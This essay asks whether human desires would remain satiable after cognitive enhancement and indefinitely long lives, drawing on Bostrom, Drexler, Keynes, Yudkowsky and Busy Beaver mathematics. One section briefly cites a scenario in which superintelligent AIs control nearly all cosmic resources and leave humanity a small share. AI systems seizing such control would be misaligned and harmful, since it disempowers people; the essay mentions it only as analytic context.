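# Whether human desires would stay satiable after cognitive enhancement and indefinitely long life

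## What satiable desires are and why they matter for dividing the cosmos

A satiable desire is one that a finite amount of resources satisfies fully or almost fully. For example, a few litres of water a day satisfy thirst, and owning a lake would add nothing. A desire is insatiable if more resources always bring substantially more satisfaction. The distinction matters for deciding how humanity should divide the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Some proposals would reserve a fixed share of it for each living person, which would not grow if that person later wanted more.

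Such proposals assume that a generous share would give people nearly everything they could want for themselves. That is easy to believe of people as they are now, but less obvious for someone who has had cognitive enhancement (any change that makes a mind larger, faster or more capable, including running it on a computer) or who expects to be alive in a billion years.

### Three utility curves

A utility curve plots a person's satisfaction against the amount of resources they have, r, counted in some fixed unit. A bounded curve such as r/(1 + r) rises quickly and then levels off below a ceiling of 1, and the first unit takes the person halfway to that ceiling. A logarithmic curve such as log₁₀(1 + r) rises by roughly one point each time resources grow tenfold. A linear curve is just r, and someone whose desire follows it has a linear preference, so they find twice the resources twice as good.

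Suppose three people, one for each curve, each hold 1,000 units. Their holdings might grow a thousandfold, or someone might offer each of them a coin flip that doubles their holding on heads and takes all of it on tails.

| Curve | Satisfaction at 1,000 units | Satisfaction at 1,000,000 units | Average result of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.65 |
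| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The person with the bounded desire has almost nothing to gain from a thousandfold increase, because she already has 99.9% of the satisfaction possible for her. The coin flip would roughly halve her expected satisfaction, and she should refuse it unless her chance of winning were above 99.95%. The person with the logarithmic desire also refuses the coin flip, since he would need about a 91% chance of winning. But each thousandfold increase adds three points to his satisfaction, and the first would double it, so he would risk everything he has for a thousandfold gain if the odds were slightly better than even. The person with the linear preference is indifferent to the coin flip, and would risk everything for a thousandfold gain at any odds better than one in a thousand.

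The numbers in one row cannot be compared with those in another. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that the standard theory leaves the zero point and the scale of a utility function open, so a score of 3 on one curve is not "more" than 0.999 on a different one. The curves do determine which gambles a person would take. For example, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. The expected number of lives is the same in both cases, so people with a linear preference would be indifferent.

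That example shows diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less satisfaction than the one before, but it does not show that the desire is satiable. The bounded and logarithmic curves both have diminishing returns, and both would lead a person to turn down the gamble, but the logarithmic curve has no ceiling. Evidence that people value their second million less than their first is also consistent with both curves.

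A satiable desire can also be expensive. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could still reach a very good future, gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. This desire would take many coins to satisfy, but a finite number. Strictly speaking, a collector who wants every galaxy has a satiable desire too. But when many people have to divide the endowment, satiability only helps if the amount that satisfies a person fits inside that person's share, so the galaxy collector might as well be insatiable.

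### Desires for oneself and desires about the world

People want things for themselves, such as pleasure, company, knowledge, possessions and more years of life. They also want things for the rest of the world, such as that no animal should suffer or that as many happy people as possible should exist. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible could use every galaxy, so a personal share would never satisfy her. Such desires make it hard to divide the cosmos, but that problem is separate from whether enhancement and long life would make people insatiable, which concerns what they want for themselves.

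Forethought finds that returns to self-interested spending typically diminish fast, while returns to altruistic spending diminish slowly or not at all. Selfish desires therefore tend to be satiable and others not, but the essay also lists coherent exceptions. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. She might want more and more shrines to her own image. Or she and a rival might each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other has, in which case no endowment could satisfy them both.

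Another Forethought essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, bases an argument about trade on preferences of this kind. In its example, each person starts by spending all their resources on "self-sims", which only that person values. They all do better by agreeing to spend everything on a good that they all value, because each person gets a million times as much of it while caring about it only a thousand times less. This calculation depends on the preferences being linear, which the essay rates as reasonably likely. So the fact that a desire is for oneself doesn't prove that it is satiable, though none of this shows how common such insatiable desires are.

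### The size of the endowment

The usual figure for the endowment, 20 billion galaxies, comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Because the expansion of space is accelerating, anything that leaves Earth today, even at the speed of light, can only reach galaxies that now lie within about 16.5 billion light years. Ord multiplies the volume of that sphere by an estimate of the density of galaxies, gets about 17.5 billion, and rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. Divided equally among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, that is about 2.4 galaxies each.

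Galaxies vary enormously in size, and most are smaller than ours. By Ord's estimates of starlight, the whole reachable region emits about a billion times as much light as the Milky Way, so an equal share would be closer to an eighth of a Milky Way than to two and a half of them. Ord estimates that the region contains 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, or between 120 billion and 12 trillion per person. *A Map of the Universe* independently estimates that our radio signals will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is near the bottom of that range.

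These figures are all upper limits. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would get a tenth as far and reach only a thousandth of the volume, leaving about one galaxy for every 400 people. Bostrom and colleagues estimate 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, exactly a thousandth of Ord's range, which is still at least 120 million stars per person. However, a star contains far more energy than it gives off as starlight. By Ord's figures, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass, whereas dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7% of it into light. There is no rush to hand out shares, because the reachable region loses only about one part in five billion of its volume each year.

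At this scale, granting everyone a fixed share seems to require very little sacrifice. If 1% of the endowment were reserved for everyone now alive, each person would still get at least a billion stars at Ord's ceiling. Whoever controls the rest would give up 1% of what they could have had, even if their own aims are linear. The essay *If the stars were given out today* considers a much less equal division, in proportion to present wealth. The poorest group, people who own less than $10,000, would still average about 3% of a Milky Way each, and the author finds it hard to imagine anyone's appetites going unsatisfied. But if humanity never left the Milky Way, the same division would give that group only about a sixth of a star per person.

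Shulman and Bostrom go further and suggest that having 0.01% of an enormously rich economy might be 90% as good for humans as having all of it. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"* fairly criticizes them for not explaining why. It also notes that Bostrom had earlier doubted something similar, because people might by then have invented new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high well-being.

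A logarithmic curve comes surprisingly close to supporting the suggestion, even though the suggestion seems to need satiable desires. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts by Ord's count, or about 1,450 watts per person. An equal share of all the starlight in reach would be about 5 × 10³⁶ watts. If the unit is a person's present consumption, the full share scores about 33.5 on the logarithmic curve, and a ten-thousandth of it scores 29.5, or 88% as much. So even when a desire has no ceiling, a small share can seem to provide most of the possible benefit, as long as the unit stays the same.

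### A year, a finite life and an unlimited life

"This share would satisfy her" can mean for a year, for a finite life, or for a life without end. These claims are easy to confuse, and some are much harder to meet than others. If a fully satisfying year takes an amount c of resources, a share larger than c is enough for that year. A life of T such years takes c times T, which a large share can cover even when T is in the billions. No finite share can cover an unlimited number of years that each take c. Without a limit on her lifespan, a finite share could be enough only if the resources needed per year fell fast enough for the total to stay finite, or if she at some point no longer wanted to go on.

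A desire can therefore be satiable within each year but insatiable over time. The LessWrong essay *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* makes this point against a scenario in which people hold tradable claims to galaxies. It argues that extra floor space in a mansion soon stops mattering, but the number of years a person can live rises almost in proportion to the resources she controls, so the owner of one galaxy has to die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. This seems right as a claim about how many years the resources can sustain. The essay does not settle whether a life a thousand times as long would be a thousand times as good for the person who lives it, or even much better at all.

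An endless life may be impossible for everyone, whatever their share. Ord notes that some schemes for surviving and computing indefinitely need structures that keep growing forever, which the accelerating expansion of space seems to rule out under the standard model of cosmology. If so, even the owner of the entire endowment would eventually die, and the comparison is between very long lives and even longer ones. Ord adds that the model could be wrong about dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the acceleration, in which case the limits might not hold.

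### What larger minds, faster minds and longer lives would change

Human biology limits desires in ways that are easy to overlook. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it caps how long people can live, how intense their pleasure can be, how large their families can grow and how much they can benefit from extra wealth. Enhancement could loosen each of these limits, and the effects would not all be the same.

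A larger mind might need more resources to be equally satisfied. On the bounded curve, satisfaction is r/(k + r), where r is a person's share of resources and k is the amount that would leave her half satisfied. Someone whose share is a thousand times k is 99.9% satisfied. If her mind then grows until k is a thousand times larger, the same share leaves her 50% satisfied, and after another thousandfold increase, 0.1%. Her desire remains satiable throughout, but her share is no longer enough to satisfy it. The logarithmic curve has the same problem. To a present-day human, a ten-thousandth of an equal share is worth 88% as much as the full share, but it is worth only about 60% as much to a mind that regards the whole output of a star like the Sun as ordinary consumption.

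A larger mind would not necessarily have a higher k. Shulman and Bostrom coin the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Such a being might need very little to be satisfied, but it might also be capable of far more well-being than any human, and so gain much more from a second galaxy.

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. One could then fit thousands of years of subjective time, meaning time as the mind experiences it, into a calendar year. Up to a point, doubling the speed takes roughly double the hardware, and beyond that each further gain takes disproportionately more. Within the proportional range, a subjective year takes about the same resources at any speed, so thinking faster mostly means that a person uses up her share in fewer calendar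 years. Moving onto a computer could also greatly reduce the resources needed for each year. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year.

At the same yearly rate, a person who lives ten times as long uses ten times the resources. They also have more time to change, and we have no evidence of what people would want after ten thousand years.

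People hold three main positions on this question. The first is that desires stay satiable, so a share ample for a human being remains ample for whatever that human becomes. The argument from abundance in Bostrom and colleagues is a natural starting point for this view. The second is that desires outgrow any share, because a growing mind keeps finding larger things to want. The third is that desires run out, because someone who lives long enough will eventually have done everything that gave her a reason to go on, and more resources would then be of no use to her.

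## The case that desires stay satiable

People who think desires will stay satiable usually start from how rich humanity could become, then argue that what a person wants for herself is small by comparison. The argument works even if her wants grow, as long as they level off somewhere below her share of that wealth.

### The Cornucopia argument

Under the heading "Cornucopia", Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence in all areas, could enlarge the economy enormously. A small fraction of that economy could then "nearly max out" many values that have diminishing returns. In their example, 5% of world output gives every human a basic income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare, entertainment and other marvels. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the incomes alone would cost about $304 trillion a year. For that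 to be only 5% of output, the world would have to produce about $6 quadrillion a year, 50 to 75 times its 2017 output, depending on how one adjusts for price differences between countries.

Six doublings of the economy would be roughly enough. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that once computers can run emulations of human brains, the economy could double every year or even every month. Their calculation is slightly off, because the incomes use up the whole 5%, leaving nothing for the healthcare and the marvels. But an economy of that size would produce $800,000 per person, so it could easily pay for them.

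They then imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1% of its output on foreign aid would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether a poor state gives 0.1% or nothing hardly matters, because neither would achieve much. For the very rich state, that difference matters a great deal, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might not. The same reasoning applies to a government that cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. It allows factory farming while the country is poor, but at some level of wealth it starts to legislate against the practice, as long as it cares about animals at all.

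Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting principle "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. If a minute fraction of all resources would satisfy some value, and nobody has much against it except the resources it would use, then it should get that fraction. They argue that many people alive today would prefer such a future, and that people who are unsure which moral views are correct could give each view its due with very few resources. They add that anyone who wants to be generous, or who recognises a duty to be generous or at least "to not be a complete jerk", has reason to work for it. Bostrom has also told Big Think that being generous generally becomes easier when one is doing well.

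These are reasons for powerful people to hand over a small share, but they don't show whether the share would satisfy the person who gets it. Bostrom and colleagues apply the principle only to values they call "resource-satiable", so applying it to enhanced people assumes that their values would be satiable, which is what is in doubt.

### Why a vast increase might end the quarrel over shares

The engineer Eric Drexler uses similar reasoning to explain why rivals might stop fighting over who gets what. In his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considers two actors dividing a stock of resources. He asks how tempting it is for one of them to go for 90% instead of half when the stock grows by 50%, and when it grows a thousandfold.

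Suppose that each actor starts with half, that satisfaction follows the logarithmic curve (one point for each tenfold increase), and that a failed grab leaves the actor with what it had at the start. The figures are then:

| Growth of the total | Gain from taking half | Gain from taking 90% | Chance of success above which grabbing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.26 | Any |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 41% |
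| Thousandfold | 3.00 | 3.26 | 92% |

An actor should try to grab 90% if growth is modest, even if the attempt will probably fail, but with thousandfold growth it should settle for half unless the grab is nearly certain to succeed. The case for settling is even stronger if a failed grab could also lead to a war that destroys what the actors already have, as Drexler fears.

The extra gain from taking 90% is 0.26 points in every row, though, so growth makes it smaller only relative to what a fair split already provides. Drexler thinks the logarithmic curve still overstates the temptation. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would be far keener to get $200,000 than to get $200 million instead of $100 million, although the curve values the two doublings equally. How much a gain seems to be worth depends on a person's current circumstances. He adds that some desires are satiable, so further gains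 lose their value even faster, and that any number of people can use the same information without using it up.

I think the point about where a person stands is correct, but it also limits the argument. Someone with today's standard of living might gladly accept a modest fraction of a vast future. But after a million years of living on $100 million a year, she would be judging from that standard of living, and doubling it might appeal to her as much as doubling ours would to us. Drexler says his argument is about a single decision over an enormous change, and that a series of small decisions would be different. So he gives a good reason why people might agree on a division now, but leaves open whether they would remain content with it.

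Some people who discuss the long-term future on internet forums are more confident. They expect their own selfish desires to be satiated almost immediately, or cannot imagine how anyone would use a significant fraction of a solar system just for themselves. At least one of them concedes that this could be a failure of imagination. That seems a serious worry, because unenhanced people are predicting the desires of minds very unlike their own.

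### Whether it still works for enhanced people

Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim about diminishing returns to "reasonable expenditure brackets", but they do not say which brackets are reasonable. An income of $40,000 surely falls within one. But a mind the size of a planet might spend more in a second than humanity has spent in its history, and nobody has observed how returns change at that scale.

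Still, a cosmic share leaves a lot of room for needs to grow. If everyone now alive shared 1% of the endowment equally, each person would get about 5 × 10³⁴ watts of starlight at the upper limit of what humanity could reach. On the bounded curve, a person's k (the amount that would leave her half satisfied) could rise to 5 × 10³¹ watts, the output of about 130,000 Suns, before her satisfaction fell below 99.9%. Even if humanity reached only a thousandth as many stars, k could rise to the output of 130 Suns. So the qualifier can still hold after a great deal of enhancement, provided that needs stop growing at some point, and there are a few reasons to expect that they would.

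Many wants can be fully satisfied. People want hunger, cold and pain to end, and once they have ended, nothing more is needed to relieve them. Moving onto a computer does not increase a person's appetite for food. Company also takes little matter and energy, since friends already exist and have their own share of resources. A larger mind might keep up a million friendships where a human manages a few dozen, and the conversations would add little to what those minds already use.

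But biology sets some of the limits on desire, and enhancement could remove them. The wish for a family is the clearest example, since a digital parent could have a billion children, each needing something to live on. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough to guarantee it a good life. Under that rule, a person who always wants more children will use up any share of resources, however modest her other tastes are.

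Many possessions take few resources to simulate. Bostrom and colleagues mention in a footnote that digital minds could dine on "electricity and virtual steaks". A virtual mansion only has to look right in the room its owner is in, and giving a second owner a copy takes almost no extra computing. In his *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone asking for a five-hundred-storey palace with a thousand identical servants. The palace would be easy to simulate, but if the servants have to be real minds with lives of their own, they would take about as much computing as a thousand other people. Someone who insists on a real mountain instead of a simulated one also loses most of the saving in resources.

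Better minds might also get more out of the same things. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "solved world" in which human labour is no longer needed for any practical purpose and human nature is fully malleable. People there could feel bliss directly, without acquiring anything to cause it. They could also learn to appreciate things more. As Alexander tells it, someone who had run out of great art could learn to notice ever finer distinctions. Bostrom is unsure whether great art would stay interesting for a billion years, but he thinks humbler pleasures can be enjoyed afresh. In a passage quoted in the review, he supposes that the 162,330th cup of tea, on a person's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. She would be drinking a little over two cups a day, and boiling the water would take about two watts on average.

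Together these points make it plausible that an enhanced person could live extremely well on a tiny fraction of her share of the cosmos's resources. It is harder to show that she would not prefer a life that used more resources if she could have one. The same technology that lets a mind enjoy tea more could let it enjoy a galaxy more. Perhaps people could choose to cultivate simple tastes, but then their modest desires would come from that choice and not from enhancement itself.

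### Two kinds of need

The main objection to the view that desires stay satiable is that some desires depend on how we compare with other people. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours' situation, and relative ones, which we feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above" our neighbours. He thought that absolute needs might be satisfied quite soon, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth.

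Keynes first gave "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" as a talk in 1928 and published it in October 1930. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, he thought humanity's economic problem might then be solved, or nearly so, in the sense that people would prefer to devote their further energies to non-economic purposes. This is a weaker condition than satiability. Someone who stops working for more money because she would rather paint could still be much happier if she were given a fortune.

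Readsome's summary of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* lists three drives that could keep people working in an age of abundance. Technology may create expensive new needs, such as life extension or digital immortality. Open-ended altruists will always find more suffering to relieve or more joy to create. And people care about their relative wealth, so a neighbour's larger yacht makes their own feel smaller. Goodreads' *Deep Utopia Quotes* includes another possibility from the book, that people may desire improvement for its own sake and so want to have more tomorrow than they have today.

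Most of these threaten satiability less than they seem to. A share of a billion stars could pay for very expensive new goods. Altruism is a desire about the rest of the world, not about what a person has for herself. Whether the desire for improvement is satiable depends on how much improvement it demands. If any increase will do, a person could consume one unit on the first day, one and a half on the second, one and three quarters on the third, and so on, without ever reaching two units a day. If she needs the same percentage increase every year, the amount she needs will eventually exceed any ceiling.

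The wish to be ahead is harder to deal with. It makes some things positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on other people having less. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of coming first in a contest in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about Bostrom's book. Even if people could turn a mountain into a pile of candy by waving a wand, they could not all come first.

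Making everyone richer does nothing about this. If everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold, the ratio of each person's wealth to the average stays the same. In a group of ten, the average rank is always 5.5. At most half of a population can have twice the average wealth, and only if the other half has nothing. Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that if everyone's aim is to outdo everyone else, no increase in a community's wealth can satisfy them.

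Most people presumably want rank as well as other things. Suppose that a quarter of each person's satisfaction depends on rank, which counts as 1 for whoever is first, 0 for whoever is last and 0.5 on average. The other three quarters come from absolute goods. Once everyone has all the absolute goods they want, average satisfaction is 87.5%, and further growth cannot raise it. One person can still become more satisfied by acquiring more, but only by overtaking somebody else.

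One person's wish to be first is satiable in the strict sense, since she needs only slightly more than the runner-up, but two people cannot both satisfy it. The Cornucopia argument therefore doesn't cover this wish. Bostrom and colleagues limit epsilon-magnanimity to values that face no direct opposition and compete with other values only for resources. Two people's wishes to outrank each other would conflict directly even if resources were unlimited.

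### Replies to the problem of rank

One reply is that people can compete in many games. The best tennis player in the world need not envy the most cited chemist, and what a community admires is partly an accident of its history. A contest among a hundred people has one winner, so for everyone to win something, people must enter a hundred such contests each, on average. That would be hard to fit into a normal human lifespan but easy over ten thousand years. People would also have to care about the games they win. If everyone agrees that one contest matters far more than the others, its champion outranks the other champions.

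Alexander raises a different problem. If people compete in robot bodies, the richest competitor buys the best body and wins, so the contest depends on resources rather than skill. Rules against unfair advantages would help, but he doubts that people could define an unfair advantage once they understand and control every source of talent. He wonders about zones where everybody has a randomly selected biological body. This seems promising to me for people who want a fair contest, but less so for someone who wants to be ahead in the wider society, since she would have to give up her advantages to enter.

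Equal shares would also limit the race, because nobody could win by being richer overall, although people could still spend their shares trying to outdo each other. Suppose that 0.1% of a share covers everything a person wants apart from rank. She could spend the other 99.9% on rivalry and still satisfy her remaining desires as well as before. This protection doesn't require equality. Drexler points out that everyone could have a high standard of living even if wealth stayed very unequal. But it protects people only from the side effects of the race. Those who want to be ahead would still be disappointed, and equal shares would disappoint everyone who wants to be the richest. The shares would also have to stay equal, which is difficult if people can sell or bet them. And Drexler makes an exception for people who value power over others. More resources would not satisfy that desire, because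 it is for other people's obedience.

Finally, competing for status may not use many resources. If two people bid for an original Van Gogh and the winner pays a galaxy, the galaxy goes to the seller and isn't used up. A chess title takes little more than the players' time and thought. When machines can make luxury goods for free, those goods will stop impressing anyone, and people who want to stand out may turn to things machines can't make more of, such as the attention of particular people. If status comes to depend on such things, a society of intensely competitive people could leave nearly all of its stars unused.

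However, a display often impresses people because it was expensive. If a monument is meant to prove that its owner can waste a galaxy, one that wastes less won't do, and the necessary waste grows as the competitors get richer. Keynes hoped for a change in morals instead. He thought that once accumulating wealth no longer mattered much to society, people would see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He expected many to keep chasing wealth, but thought the rest would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. That could happen, and it would greatly reduce the waste, but I don't see why abundance alone would cause it.

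Enhancement could also give people something new to compete over. If they come to rank each other by the speed or size of their minds, anyone who wants to maintain her rank will have to keep enlarging her mind. This competition could raise k for everyone who takes part. Some of them might have been content with their shares and enlarged their minds only because their neighbours did.

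## The case that growing minds come to want more than any fixed share

People might also enlarge their minds with no rival to keep up with, because the things they used to enjoy have become too easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, considered this possibility when he asked whether eternal life would be boring. Yudkowsky, who is best known for his warnings about advanced AI, later developed the essay into fun theory, an inquiry into what would keep very long and enhanced lives worth living. He is hopeful, and thinks people need never run out of worthwhile things to do. But someone who agrees with him could use his reasons to argue against fixed shares:

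1. To stay worth living, a life has to keep offering problems that are new to the person living it.
2. A mind that stays the same size eventually tires of the problems it can understand.
3. A larger mind can always find new problems, so a person who lives long enough will want to enlarge hers again and again.
4. Larger minds take more matter and energy, so at some point she will want more than any fixed share contains.

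Yudkowsky's essays are about boredom and not about dividing the cosmos, and they support some of these steps much better than others.

### Why a smarter mind needs new problems

The 2002 essay uses the Rubik's Cube as an example. Someone who has never seen anything like it has to work out some deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. Solving a second scrambled Cube can still be fun, but less so, and getting much more out of it requires inventing a new game, such as undoing a scramble of only a few moves. A smarter mind runs out of new problems faster because it generalises better. A larger, four-dimensional Cube might seem entirely new to a human who knows the ordinary one, but an enhanced mind might recognise it as the same puzzle.

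Yudkowsky replies that greater intelligence gives a mind more new problems to enjoy than it makes boring. Humans get bored with tasks that could occupy an ape for years, but they can also work on kinds of problems that no ape can understand. He infers that the number of enjoyable problems, which he calls "fun space", grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly. The number of possible problems does grow exponentially with the maximum length of their descriptions, but he admits that he has no mathematical argument that the number of comprehensible ones does too, let alone the number of enjoyable ones.

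New problems would also have to matter to the person solving them. He suggests attaching emotional drives like hunger to an ever-expanding range of new problems, with small rewards along the way as well as a burst of pleasure at the end. Food itself won't work, because there are only so many good meals to try.

The essay is inconsistent about whether lasting fun requires new problems. It first offers one sufficient source of lasting fun and allows that there may be others, but later calls emotional involvement in new problems "necessary and sufficient". The argument against fixed shares needs such involvement to be necessary, because if a person could enjoy her 162,330th cup of tea as much as an earlier one, as Bostrom supposes, she could have lasting fun without harder problems.

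Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Complex Novelty* (2008), a reply to Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. In the novel, a character named Peer lives on a computer and has altered his own mind so that he loves carving table legs. He has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, because the last leg taught Peer nothing that the others hadn't.

The essay places fun between the trivial and the impossible. Learning uses up fun, since nobody can have the same insight twice, but it also brings new problems within reach. Someone who has mastered the Rubik's Cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Yudkowsky thinks enlarging the brain would do the same on a larger scale, because he believes some insights require a brain of sufficient size and design. He doesn't defend this belief in the essay, and he notes that Egan seems to disagree and think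 humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, a person could take on harder problems with her existing mind, given enough time and notebooks.

The comparison with apes is suggestive but not conclusive. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans plainly have far more than three times as many ways to enjoy themselves. But the range of activities humans enjoy has grown through history without needing any change in the brain. People had brains like ours long before anyone invented the Rubik's Cube, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, attribute this growth to technology, which has brought new experiences and more free time.

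### The Busy Beaver argument

*Complex Novelty* argues that larger minds would never run out of deep things to discover. Its argument uses a puzzle about Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with n states follows a small table of rules, which gets longer as n grows. If it starts on a blank tape, it either stops or runs forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping.

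BB(2) is 6, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed that BB(5) was 47,176,870 but had not proved it. An online collaboration has since proved it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025).

No single program can compute BB(n) for every n. Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether a given n-state machine ever stops by running it for that many steps and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this question for all machines. So every fixed method fails for some n, and going further takes an idea that the method did not contain. Yudkowsky thinks this points to an infinite sequence of deep insights, none of which reduces to the ones before it. He calls the argument suggestive but inconclusive, and says it works only by loose analogy.

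The difficulty starts early. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, describe a six-state machine called Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to simple arithmetic on two numbers, a and b:

- It starts with a = 0 and b = 4.
- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd when a is already 0, the machine stops.

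The first few pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). Even values add two to a and odd values subtract one, so a tends to rise and the machine looks extremely unlikely to stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* reports an estimated chance of less than one in 10^200,000,000. But by October 2026 nobody had proved that Antihydra runs forever. In August it was one of 1,094 six-state machines that nobody had shown to halt or run forever, so BB(6) was also unknown.

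Turing's theorem guarantees that no method will be enough forever, but not that the next idea will be deep or that anyone will enjoy finding it. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* could not see why solving the nth arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than carving the nth table leg. That seems a fair challenge, and Yudkowsky anticipates part of it. He grants that a person might not want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines, and says he is addressing only how much novelty exists.

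Recent mathematics offers evidence for both sides. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, says that the space of mathematical problems is infinite and their difficulty unbounded, so the frontier will always expand. But in a post a month earlier, Tao (2026) described promising problems as the scarce resource, now that even a rumour of someone working on one can set off a rush to solve it with AI. Tao warns, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that people are mining good problems in a "non-renewable fashion". The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with the company's AI models on 20 November.

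Someone who enjoys learning can still discover the Cube for herself, however many others have solved it, but someone who only enjoys being first has to work at the frontier and keep growing if other minds do. Another reader of *Complex Novelty* expects everyone to end up enjoying only being first. Once people can copy an insight directly from one brain to another, he argues, working it out the slow way will feel like pretending, so an insight will be fun only if it is new to everybody.

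### What harder problems cost

A person who needs a larger mind to enjoy harder problems also needs more hardware, memory and energy. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram says he thinks brains can predict events without simulating every detail because the world contains regularities. He holds that there are infinitely many of these regularities, and that a larger brain could keep more of them in mind at once. By his count, a human has about 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many as a cat, and unlike a cat can put words together into sentences. Nobody knows what another thousandfold increase would make possible.

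His figures for artificial neural networks give a rough idea of what a larger memory would require. A network can remember an amount of text equal to a few times its number of connections, and the computing needed to train it is roughly the number of connections multiplied by the amount of text. To remember ten times as much, a network therefore needs ten times the connections and a hundred times the computing. These figures are for current methods, and a future mind might do much better.

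A mind with a finite memory also faces a limit that no method can remove. It can be in only a finite number of states, so if it lived forever it would eventually have to repeat itself. In this sense endless novelty takes endless resources. But the limit is very far away. If each of the 100 trillion connections in a human brain stored a single bit, the number of possible states would have about 30 trillion digits. A mind that passed through a trillion new states every second for a trillion years would get through about 3 × 10³¹ of them, a number with only 32 digits. Most of those states would differ in ways that nobody could notice, and someone who wanted to keep all her memories would run out of room much sooner. Her wish to remember and understand more would push her to grow long before she had exhausted the possible states of her brain.

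Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, imagines that superintelligent AIs control nearly all of the cosmic endowment and leave humanity a tiny part. The AIs could make life there as good as those resources allow, since good design would take them almost no effort. But a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so people with a small share could never grow to the level of the strongest minds. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and energy is running low, a small share would also limit how long a mind of any given size could last before it had to shrink or stop.

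Both claims seem right as physics. How much they matter for a generous share is less clear, partly because of another limit Nesov mentions. Only so much matter can gather around one star, and a mind spread over several stars has to wait for signals to cross between them. Light from the nearest star takes a little over four years to reach us, which would feel like more than 4,000 years to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human. So a fast mind might gain little by growing beyond a single star system. If so, a person with a billion stars could build a mind about as large as anyone's and still have a huge reserve of fuel. The worry about growth is far more serious for someone with only a sixth of a star, as the poorest might have if humanity never left the Milky Way.

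It also matters why a person would mind being unable to reach the level of the strongest. If she can't bear to be weaker than others, she has one of Keynes's relative needs, and giving everyone more would not help her, though equal shares might. If she wants to keep growing for its own sake, equal shares would not satisfy her, and even the owner of the entire endowment would eventually reach a limit.

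### Whether endless problems mean endless wants

The essay *thinking (ever better) will continue* argues that "how should one think?" is an infinite problem, and that thinking is most of what advanced minds do and enjoy. It therefore rejects the idea that a civilisation will first work everything out and then settle down to enjoy itself. If this is correct, an enhanced person would mainly want to understand things, so it is a mistake to ask how many palaces would satisfy her. The author expects that thinking will not end for more than ten billion years, even at the 2024 rate.

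But the essay concedes that the use of energy and computation could grow in a burst and then slow for a long era, perhaps even decline. A person might keep improving her thinking on a constant budget, in which case a fixed share would be enough.

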